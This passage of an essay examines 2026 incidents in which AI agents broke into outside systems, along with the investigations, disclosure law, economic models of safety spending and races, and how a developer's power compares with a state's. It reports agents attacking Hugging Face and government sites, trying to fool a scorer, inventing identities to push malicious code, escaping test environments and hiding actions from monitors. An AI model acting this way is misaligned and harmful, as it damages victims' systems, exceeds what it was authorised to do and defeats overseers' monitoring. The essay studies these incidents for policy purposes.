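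### Investigating, and letting others investigate

A developer has an obvious interest in the conclusion of an investigation into itself. On July 30, Anthropic put more of the blame for its first three break-ins on the test set-up than on the models, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It did so partly because the models had said in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased towards the answer that let the models carry on. The company deserves credit for correcting itself, but for six weeks the public had only the explanation that was more favourable to it.

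OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 joined the attack. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

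The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about the attack's purpose. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, gives the attack as an example of models trying to steal the solutions to a test. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent from studying the scorer.

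All this access depended on OpenAI's invitation, and the company set the terms:

- OpenAI chose the period, from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records the investigators read were from July 7 or later. The warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response were out of scope.
- The first visit was to last two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data.
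- METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the arrangement. METR states that, unless the report says otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

METR's investigation depended on an invitation. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and they acknowledge that this influenced their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts.

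A commenter on the LessWrong forum, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The comparison is a good one because an airline can't choose which days before a crash the investigators may examine. OpenAI chose the period for this investigation and left out May, when its staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

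METR has since gone further, asking that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). A company could agree to this voluntarily, as OpenAI did in part, but it could also refuse after the next incident, when it might have more to hide.

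### Repair and publication

Hugging Face, the victim, did much of the repair work. It rebuilt its compromised servers, replaced its credentials and advised its users to replace theirs. Its analysts first tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The analysts then used an open-weight model on their own machines. OpenAI's agents had been running without such safeguards.

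OpenAI then gave Hugging Face access to its restricted security models and worked with it on the investigation. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been "no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The two companies have reasons to stay on good terms that a victim such as a dental clinic would not have. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI over the attack, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

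OpenAI's first public account, on July 21, described the incident in general terms and left out the warnings from May and June. Three days later, AI executives were pressing for details, while OpenAI's president avoided questions about it (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)). At the end of the month, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the victim's long technical account with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI's full report, published on August 26, was 37 pages long, compared with 91 for the outside investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In the report, OpenAI disclosed the early warnings and conceded that some could have led to an earlier response.

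Victims do not always want quick publication. In September, Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready. A short delay is reasonable while someone fixes the vulnerability, provided that the victim has a say in its length. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had let most of the delay pass before the government knew about the breach.

### Eighteen incidents and no rate

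Lemieux and Abouzeid have made the most systematic study of the 2026 incidents so far, but they explain why it cannot show how often AI agents do such things or whether one developer's agents do them more than another's.

They looked for incidents made public between February and September 2026 that had a primary source, such as a developer's disclosure, a government report, an independent investigation or a victim's own account. They excluded incidents known only from the press. Both authors coded each incident separately, then resolved their disagreements. They rated how certain it was that an AI agent had acted, and separately how certain the reason was. For most incidents the first rating was high and the second was medium or low.

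The total of 18 is only approximate. The article lists at least 19 cases if each of Anthropic's four break-ins counts separately. METR has documented 44 cases using a broader standard that includes faking results.

The study is more useful for identifying which controls failed. Monitoring was missing at OpenAI, and Hugging Face's software recognized the attack but did not alert the staff on call. In Anthropic's worst case, the partner's isolation and a software registry's filter against throwaway email addresses both failed. The control that held was a volunteer programmer, who refused to accept malicious code during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), even though an agent invented several identities to persuade them. These observations are about particular failures and are not presented as proof of what causes such incidents in general.

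An incident enters a record like this only if somebody notices it and somebody discloses it. So, roughly,

reported incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share disclosed.

Counts of disclosed incidents can make a careful developer look worse than a careless one. Suppose each runs a million tests. The careless developer has 100 incidents, monitors a fifth of its runs and discloses half of what it finds, so the public hears of 10. The careful developer has 20 incidents, notices 90 percent of them and discloses all of those, so the public hears of 18. These figures are invented, but monitoring a fifth of runs is realistic, because OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of the samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. Most entries in the study's list also rest on the developer's own account.

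Calculating a rate also requires the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, and in this record only AISI supplied it. In late July it ran 122 tests and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or about 8 percent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 such actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35. AISI had switched on internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the same rate can't be assumed to hold for ordinary users. But its figures allow a comparison between the two companies' models, which neither company's disclosures do.

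### What US law makes a company disclose

American law required very little of this disclosure. According to CNA's mid-September review of the rules, the federal duty to tell investors about serious cybersecurity incidents did not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither was a listed company when these incidents happened. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and federal rules add duties for businesses such as hospitals and banks. These laws mainly concern exposed data, but an agent that reads program files, as in the Medicare portal, or sends a false tip may expose no personal information.

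The duty to notify under such laws also usually starts with the organization that held the data. If an agent copied the dental clinic's patient files, the clinic would have to write to its patients, even if it did not know whose agent was responsible. A developer that knew the agent was its own could often say nothing without breaking these particular laws.

California's SB 53 applies to developers and requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that its provision on deceptive models excludes behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. On their reading, nearly every incident in their study falls outside the law, though they defer to lawyers on the question. Reports under SB 53 also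 go to the state, so filing one would not by itself inform the victim.

Anthropic could therefore probably have not disclosed what happened in Philadelphia without breaking any disclosure law, and it deserves credit for disclosing it. A bill in Congress would require developers to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. A simpler rule might help victims more. A developer that learns its system has entered someone else's computers would have to tell the owner within a few days.

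### The hearing in Sydney

Australia had no such rule either when it learned of the Medicare breach, and the company responsible was based overseas. A parliamentary inquiry into AI called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear. Sam Altman declined, and OpenAI sent Kwon, who opened the hearing on October 6 with an apology (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable", and Kwon said the company's response had been "not good enough".

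The committee received specific statements as well as an apology. Kwon said publicly that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, that the company knew of no others, and that it would now warn victims immediately. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a similar Australian case. The committee can hold either statement against the company if it proves false, but it had no practical way to check them because the records were on the companies' own systems.

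OpenAI had reasons to send a senior executive even though Altman stayed away. It wants to do business in Australia, and AI companies are asking the country to relax its copyright law. The Australian government also hopes American AI companies will invest there. A small country with less to offer might have received only the email.

Both sides said they favoured or were open to mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Kwon told the committee that a legal framework would give companies "clear expectations", and the government said it was considering one. The government also set up a taskforce, began a review of its own computer systems and looked into whether the breach had violated Australian law. The affair has strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

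On November 23, at a senator's request, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. They showed when OpenAI had documented the incident and how long its email had gone unread. Parliament could publish them without OpenAI's permission because the government had copies. OpenAI still has the logs of what its agent did that morning.

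## Whether dominance makes a developer more careful

Anthropic was probably not legally required to tell the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip. Whether a developer keeps doing such things voluntarily depends partly on what it gains and loses by them, and a dominant developer has more to gain and lose than a small one.

### Why a dominant developer might act alone

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups often fail to pay for things that benefit all their members. Each member gets the benefit whether or not it pays, so each waits for the others to pay. But Olson argued that a member will pay the whole cost if its share of the benefit is large enough.

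Suppose a team that tracks AI-assisted extortion would cost $20 million a year and save AI companies $50 million a year in lost business. If five companies have equal shares of the market, each would gain $10 million, so none would pay for the team alone. A company with 80 percent of the market would gain $40 million and would pay even if its competitors contributed nothing. Olson expected a group member in this position to spend too little, though, because it ignores what the others gain.

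Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, made a parallel claim about states in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that a stable world economy needs one leading country to keep its markets open and lend to others in a crisis. In his account, the slump after 1929 was so deep and long because Britain could no longer do this and the United States would not. The United States had the means but raised its tariffs instead, so the example also shows that a dominant party may not act even when it can.

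A lead also gives a company time. A developer six months ahead of its rivals can spend three months on extra tests and still release first. Other companies may then copy its habits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies soon take more interest in those practices. He thinks this "race to the top" works better for the leading company, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the benefit doesn't justify the faster pace. He argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, and that a company can set an example from second place.

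### A simple model of safety spending

A small model, with invented figures, shows how far a company might fall short. Suppose that a developer would cause an expected harm of *H*₀ a year if it spent nothing on safety, and that each extra million dollars removes the same percentage of whatever harm remains. After it spends *x*, the expected harm is *H*₀ × exp(−*kx*), where *k* measures how well the spending works. The company bears only a share λ of this harm, for instance through damages and lost customers. Other people bear the rest. The company's total cost is therefore

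*x* + λ × *H*₀ × exp(−*kx*).

It keeps spending until another dollar would save it less than a dollar. That gives three results:

- the company spends (1/*k*) × ln(*k*λ*H*₀);
- society would want it to spend (1/*k*) × ln(*kH*₀);
- the shortfall is (1/*k*) × ln(1/λ).

Let *H*₀ be $50,000 million and *k* be 0.01 per $ million, so that each million spent removes about 1 percent of the remaining harm. If the company bears a tenth of the harm, it spends about $391 million, although spending about $621 million would minimize the total of harm and spending. The table gives the results for other shares, in millions of dollars.

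| Share of harm the company bears (λ) | Safety spending | Expected harm remaining | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 621 | 100 | 721 |
| 50% | 552 | 200 | 752 |
| 10% | 391 | 1,000 | 1,391 |
| 1% | 161 | 10,000 | 10,161 |
| 0.2% | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

With a 10 percent share, the company saves $230 million and leaves $900 million more in expected harm than it should. Making the technology more dangerous doesn't change the shortfall, because the company would spend more but the amount society wants it to spend would also rise.

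Size helps even if λ stays at 10 percent. Suppose ten companies split the same users equally, so that each faced $5,000 million of harm and had to build its own safeguards. Each would spend about $161 million. Together they would spend about $1,600 million and leave $10,000 million of expected harm, ten times as much as the single company would leave. This assumes that a safeguard costs the same for a billion users as for a hundred million. That is roughly true of training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but not of employing people to read reports like the bookkeeper's.

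### What changes the company's share of the harm

Liability raises λ, because a company that has to pay for an injury has a reason to prevent it. Amodei wants any new AI law to leave existing liability in place, but in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety. The obstacles in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits support him on that point.

Reputation also raises λ, especially for a dominant developer. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October, it warned investors that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A company with 80 percent of the industry's revenue would suffer most of that damage, whoever caused the incident. It would therefore have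 a much stronger selfish reason than a company with 5 percent to warn a competitor about a flaw.

Limited liability lowers λ when the possible harm is very large. The expected harm of $50 billion in the example could come from a 1 percent chance of a $5 trillion disaster. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, people expected Anthropic's value to top $1 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could lose no more than that, a fifth of the harm, so λ could not exceed 20 percent however strict the courts were.

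λ is also low when the victims aren't customers. The dental clinic has no subscription to cancel, and the developer's customers may never hear about the extortion. Even customers who do hear about it may stay if they have nowhere else to go, as Facebook's users in Myanmar did through years of badly handled complaints.

Dominance therefore gives a developer more reason to prevent a disaster that would frighten the public away from AI altogether, but less reason to answer the bookkeeper's letter well, because it would lose almost nothing by ignoring her.

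### Adding rivals

The spending model leaves out competitors, who may get ahead while a company is being careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this problem as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working well and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

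A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others choose.

The chance of disaster depends on how many teams there are and what they know about one another. The figures below follow from the paper's formulas, with *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

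| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. If no team knows how capable it or its rivals are, a team in a crowded race will probably lose anyway, so it risks little by cutting its precautions. When every team's capabilities are known to all, the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader if there are more teams.

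Knowledge is dangerous because a leader who knows a rival is close will take more risks to stay ahead. When capability matters little and enmity is low, however, publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Reducing enmity always lowers the chance of disaster. With two fully informed teams, that chance drops from 42 to 23 percent if enmity (*e*) falls from 1 to 0.5.

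When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be more careful the further ahead it is. Its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The runner-up can overtake only by being even less careful than the leader. If the lead is large enough, winning isn't worth the extra danger to the runner-up, so the leader can keep its precautions. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 produces a safety level of only 0.3, and therefore a 70 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more allows full safety.

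These results depend on a single race with a single prize. AI developers release new models every few months and often swap places, so a company can recover from losing the lead. It may also suffer for an incident that its rivals avoided, whereas in the race model a disaster hits every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. The teams in the model still cut corners, so making a company pay for more of the harm might not be enough if it is afraid of losing to a rival.

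*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In its model, the players deploy early however large the potential catastrophe is. If a company expects its rival to go ahead anyway, and a disaster would hurt both of them equally, its own restraint does not protect it.

### Pledges that depend on competitors

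Anthropic's February 2026 policy, which dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause, is close to the race model's formula. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since the best model typically remains the best for about seven weeks, Anthropic may seldom have the lead that a pause would require.

People at Anthropic have explained the change in similar terms. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying it could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic gave in to it, but his account suggests how competition can weaken a pledge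 without anyone openly breaking it, because staff only have to convince themselves that their model hasn't crossed the threshold.

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, as Gallagher recounts, it released a model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test, explaining that the rule did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

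Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the best evidence that a lead can let a developer be more careful. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range in May, so Anthropic had apparently lost its lead in cyber skills by June. This is what the argument from slack would predict, though Anthropic also had a great deal to lose if criminals used Mythos to attack hospitals.

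### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI paused some of its training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and moved resources to safety work (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

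In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They decided to pause without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. A company in the race model would have kept training, because it had close rivals and no assurance that they would stop too.

Both pauses followed incidents, which probably explain them better than dominance does. The summer's break-ins had brought investigations, lawsuits and bad publicity, so another failure would have harmed OpenAI more than the same failure in the spring. The company itself was also in some danger, because its agents had started taking over its internal systems in July. Both factors would raise λ in the spending model. OpenAI could have paused for these reasons without being dominant or unusually public-spirited.

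The pauses were also short, and the company decided for itself when to end them. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that a pilot review had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

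OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorized, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September. Giving up a product was probably more expensive than losing a few days of training. But an AI agent that exceeds its instructions is dangerous to its paying customers, so a company with no concern for anyone else might still refuse to sell it, especially after a summer of break-ins.

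### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei writes that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

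Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). It plans to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

Of all the pauses in 2026, Anthropic's month-long training pause looks most like caution that nobody forced on the company. Anthropic said in its October filing for investors that it had delayed the training to guard against the theft of its weights and intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). However, better security protects Anthropic as well as the public, because a competitor could use stolen weights without paying to train a model. A company that bears most of the loss from a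 theft has reason to prevent one even if it has little concern for the public.

The delay may also have had less effect than it seems. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post noted that OpenAI had slowed down by a similar amount in the autumn, so Anthropic may not have lost much ground. Anthropic's smaller research projects also continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that such a delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and says it is probably slightly too low.

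Anthropic has also committed that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that makes later models more capable. The group estimates that if a company followed this rule throughout the period when AI is automating AI research, full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks. The group's estimates come from an uncertain model, but they suggest that this commitment matters more than the action that made the headlines.

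Outsiders cannot easily check either commitment. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company decides which research the 14-day rule covers. The same critic accepts that the training was probably delayed, because a false statement to investors can have legal consequences. The evaluators Anthropic has let into the company might be able to confirm the dates.

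Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 19. It had warned them that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, and some may object if that happens.

### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

Before the November delay, Amodei (2026) had called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to slow down, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents might do. Anthropic itself committed only to letting in outside evaluators, and Amodei left limits on the pace of development to agreements among companies and governments. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

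The race model explains this combination well. Each company might prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing, but still refuse to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise concluded from the filing that the company would do most of its pacing only with the rest of the industry.

Public pressure probably affected the timing. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the endorsements came days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI. Some pressure also comes from employees. Many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column. A company that could lose its best researchers by being careless has more reason to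 be careful.

On November 30, Amodei asked Congress to make frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. He had already called for the government to have the power to block a release, and he now wants that power to cover training too. OpenAI proposed that developers should have to prove their safeguards before passing each new level of capability, so that careful companies would not fall behind. Ya Libnan noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

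David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. He argues that they can absorb fixed compliance costs that small ones can't. A $10 million audit, for example, would burden a start-up much more than Anthropic. His argument is a good reason not to treat a company's support for regulation as proof of its concern for safety. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models, which few start-ups train.

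OpenAI has also begun publishing how its models' perplexity changes over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI uses it as a rough indicator of general capability. In the race model, publishing capabilities is usually dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement. OpenAI hopes its figures will help developers set shared limits, but until then they mainly help its rivals judge how far behind they are.

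## How a company's power differs from that of states and international bodies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked governments for limits on all frontier developers, because neither can impose such limits on other developers. A dominant developer can close an account in seconds and change how its model answers a billion people, but it can't search a house, summon a witness or order a competitor to stop training. The table compares such a company with a democratic state and an international body such as a UN agency. It describes how each normally works, though many real states fall short of that description.

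| | Dominant developer | Democratic state | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Ownership, and contracts with users | Constitution and elections | A treaty or resolution that states agreed to |
| Power to compel | Can refuse service | Fines, searches, arrest | Usually persuasion; members do any enforcing |
| Territorial reach | Wherever people use its systems | Its own territory, and companies that trade there | Its member states |
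| Access to information | Complete for its own systems, almost none for rivals' | Can demand records, if it knows what to ask for | What members and companies agree to hand over |
| Speed | Minutes to days | Hours under an existing law, years for a new one | Usually years |
| Right of appeal | To the company, and occasionally to a court | To a court | Rare for individuals |
| Who can remove the decision-makers | Board and shareholders | Voters and the legislature | Member states |
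| If it fails or changes its mind | Rules can change overnight; nobody has to take over its work | Offices survive a change of government; repealing a law takes a public vote | Members can leave or stop paying |

A company makes people follow its rules mainly by threatening to stop serving them. This threat is weak when people can easily switch to another model. But if only one developer's model were good enough for a translator's work, losing access to it could end her career, much as losing a licence ends a doctor's. Dominance therefore makes a company's power more like a state's, but it does not add the courts and elections that restrain a state.

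A developer can close an account in Seoul as easily as one in San Francisco, while the FBI had to ask the South Korean police to find the man who had threatened Anthropic. But a developer sees only its own systems. A state can demand records from every company on its territory, though it must first know that there is something to ask about. Australia did not know this until someone read OpenAI's email about Medicare.

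States act slowly mainly when they need a new rule. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it three years later. By contrast, the June ban on two of Anthropic's models required only a letter under existing export control law.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause by publishing a new version of its policy, whereas a legislature that wants to drop a safety duty has to vote on it in public, and its members may lose their seats. Rules that a president makes alone are less durable than legislation. The Biden administration adopted export controls on some model weights in January 2025, but the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it (Chesterman, 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect?*).

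A company can also go out of business. If a developer went bankrupt, the staff who read the reports it receives would lose their jobs, and no one would be obliged to take over their work. When a city goes bankrupt, its police still respond to calls.

### Banning a user and searching a home

Suppose the bookkeeper was wrong and her colleague really was writing a crime novel. The developer has closed his account, and the police have searched his flat. Both have treated an innocent man badly, but he can do much more about the police's mistake than about the developer's.

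The Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between someone who acts and a forum that can judge the action. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, restates his account as three conditions:

- *Information*: the forum can observe what the actor did.
- *Debate*: the forum can require the actor to justify it.
- *Judgment*: the forum can impose consequences if the justification isn't good enough.

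The ban meets these conditions poorly. The novelist may learn which rule the company thinks he broke, but perhaps not which messages led to the ban. He can appeal, but the company's own staff will decide. Few appeals to Anthropic succeed, and an outsider cannot tell whether this is because the company bans the right people or because it hears appeals badly. The novelist could sue for breach of contract, but he would have accepted terms that give the company wide discretion to close accounts.

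Better records would help only if someone could act on them. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, distinguish answerability, which a record can provide, from accountability, which requires that the explanation can lead to a correction or a penalty. They propose recording the name of the person behind each consequential decision, what any critic said beforehand and whether the decision could still be undone. No forum exists that could use such a record of the ban to question the person responsible.

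American police normally need a warrant to search a home, and to get one they must convince a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. They must leave a copy of the warrant and a list of what they took. If prosecutors charge the resident, he can ask a court to exclude evidence from an unlawful search. He can also sue the officers, complain to the city or vote against the mayor who appointed the police chief.

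These protections often fall short. The judge hears only from the police before signing the warrant, and officers can enter without one in an emergency. The legal doctrine of qualified immunity shields many officers from paying damages. A person who is never charged has no trial at which to challenge the evidence. Still, at each stage someone outside the police force can rule against the police.

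A police search usually does more harm than a company's ban on a user, so it is reasonable to demand more accountability for the search. This difference is a weaker reason to demand less of the company when a ban leads to a search. A judge may approve a warrant because of what the developer told the police, and the courts then control the process only after the company's judgement has started it.

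### Why a fair procedure is not enough

A developer could fix much of this by giving the novelist its reasons and letting an independent panel hear his appeal. Meta, which owns Facebook, has a similar panel called the Oversight Board, whose outside experts review decisions about posts and publish their reasoning. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, accepts that such procedures can make a company less arbitrary. But he thinks they can justify only *how* Meta moderates speech, not *why* it should have so much power over speech. He cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who points out that a corporation's authority does not come from the consent of the people it governs, however fair its procedures become.

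A company can use its power fairly without settling whether it should have that power. A landlord who owns every house in a town might give each tenant a hearing before an eviction, listen carefully and explain his decision. He would be a much better landlord than one who just changes the locks, but the tenants may still ask why one man decides who can live in the town, and more hearings would not answer that question.

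Abiri treats a power as legitimate if people recognize it as rightful, and proposes three principles for earning that recognition. *Integration* means making the rules in institutions the public already accepts as authoritative, such as a parliament. *Familiarity* means giving reasons in a form that local people can follow, and *contestation* means offering an impartial review that can change the result. A developer could provide contestation and much of familiarity by itself, but it needs a public body for integration.

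A weakness of this approach is that people can misjudge who deserves their trust. A company with a likeable chatbot and a large advertising budget might win recognition it hasn't earned, and an honest court might lose recognition after an unpopular ruling. Abiri's test is therefore a better guide to whether people will resist a power than to whether they should.

Rost uses a stricter test, which requires reasons that everyone subject to a decision could reasonably accept. He adds the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination. On Pettit's view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can stop being kind whenever he likes. Similarly, a developer that treats every user fairly still dominates them if nobody could stop it from treating them unfairly.

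Rost applied six tests, including legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, to six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Legitimacy and non-domination came under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a system or to keep working under stress. Those two abilities depended more on how well designed the institution was.

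The strain extended beyond private companies. Rost rated the sentencing software used by public courts as strained on legitimacy because defendants cannot inspect the commercial tool that influences their sentences. Rost rated the US Food and Drug Administration's control of medical AI devices "strong" on accountability because the agency publishes its decisions, faces questions from Congress and can order recalls. These are one person's ratings of six cases, and Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The voluntary commitments also combined the most capable systems with the weakest institutional design, so the study can't separate their effects.

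Someone in danger might find the difference between a company's power and a state's irrelevant. A woman whose husband is about to shoot her needs the warning to reach the police, and it matters little to her who authorized the company to read his messages. When Facebook banned Myanmar's commander-in-chief, waiting for a legitimate authority to act would have meant waiting for a state that his army dominated.

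Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane developed a version of this reply in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They argued that an international institution can be legitimate without meeting the democratic standards of a good state. Among other things, it must avoid serious injustice, live up to its stated aims and provide benefits that people would otherwise lack. If a better institution becomes feasible, the case for supporting the old one weakens.

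"The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) is about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which answer at least partly to governments, so a private company has more to do to show that its power is legitimate. But one of the paper's conditions suits a dominant developer well. It says that an institution's legitimacy is weakened if a feasible alternative would provide significantly greater benefits. This supports the company's work on urgent threats only while nobody else can do it. It gives much less support to a company that writes general rules about what a billion people may discuss, since a legislature usually has time to write them.

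### Cloudflare's three removals

Cloudflare protects websites from attackers who try to knock them offline with floods of traffic. Without such protection, a site with many enemies may not stay up for long. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, has argued publicly that he should not have the power to withdraw it, but he has used that power three times.

In August 2017, Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site that had mocked a woman killed at a far-right rally in Charlottesville. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, told his staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to kick the site off the internet. "No one should have that power," he added. He wrote in a public post that he was less worried about free speech than about due process, meaning that people should know the rules in advance and can expect consistent decisions.

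Two years later, a gunman killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, after apparently posting a manifesto on the message board 8chan. Cloudflare dropped 8chan within two days. In the announcement, Prince admitted that removing the Daily Stormer had achieved little, since the site had found another provider and was boasting of more readers than ever. 8chan was back under a new name within three months.

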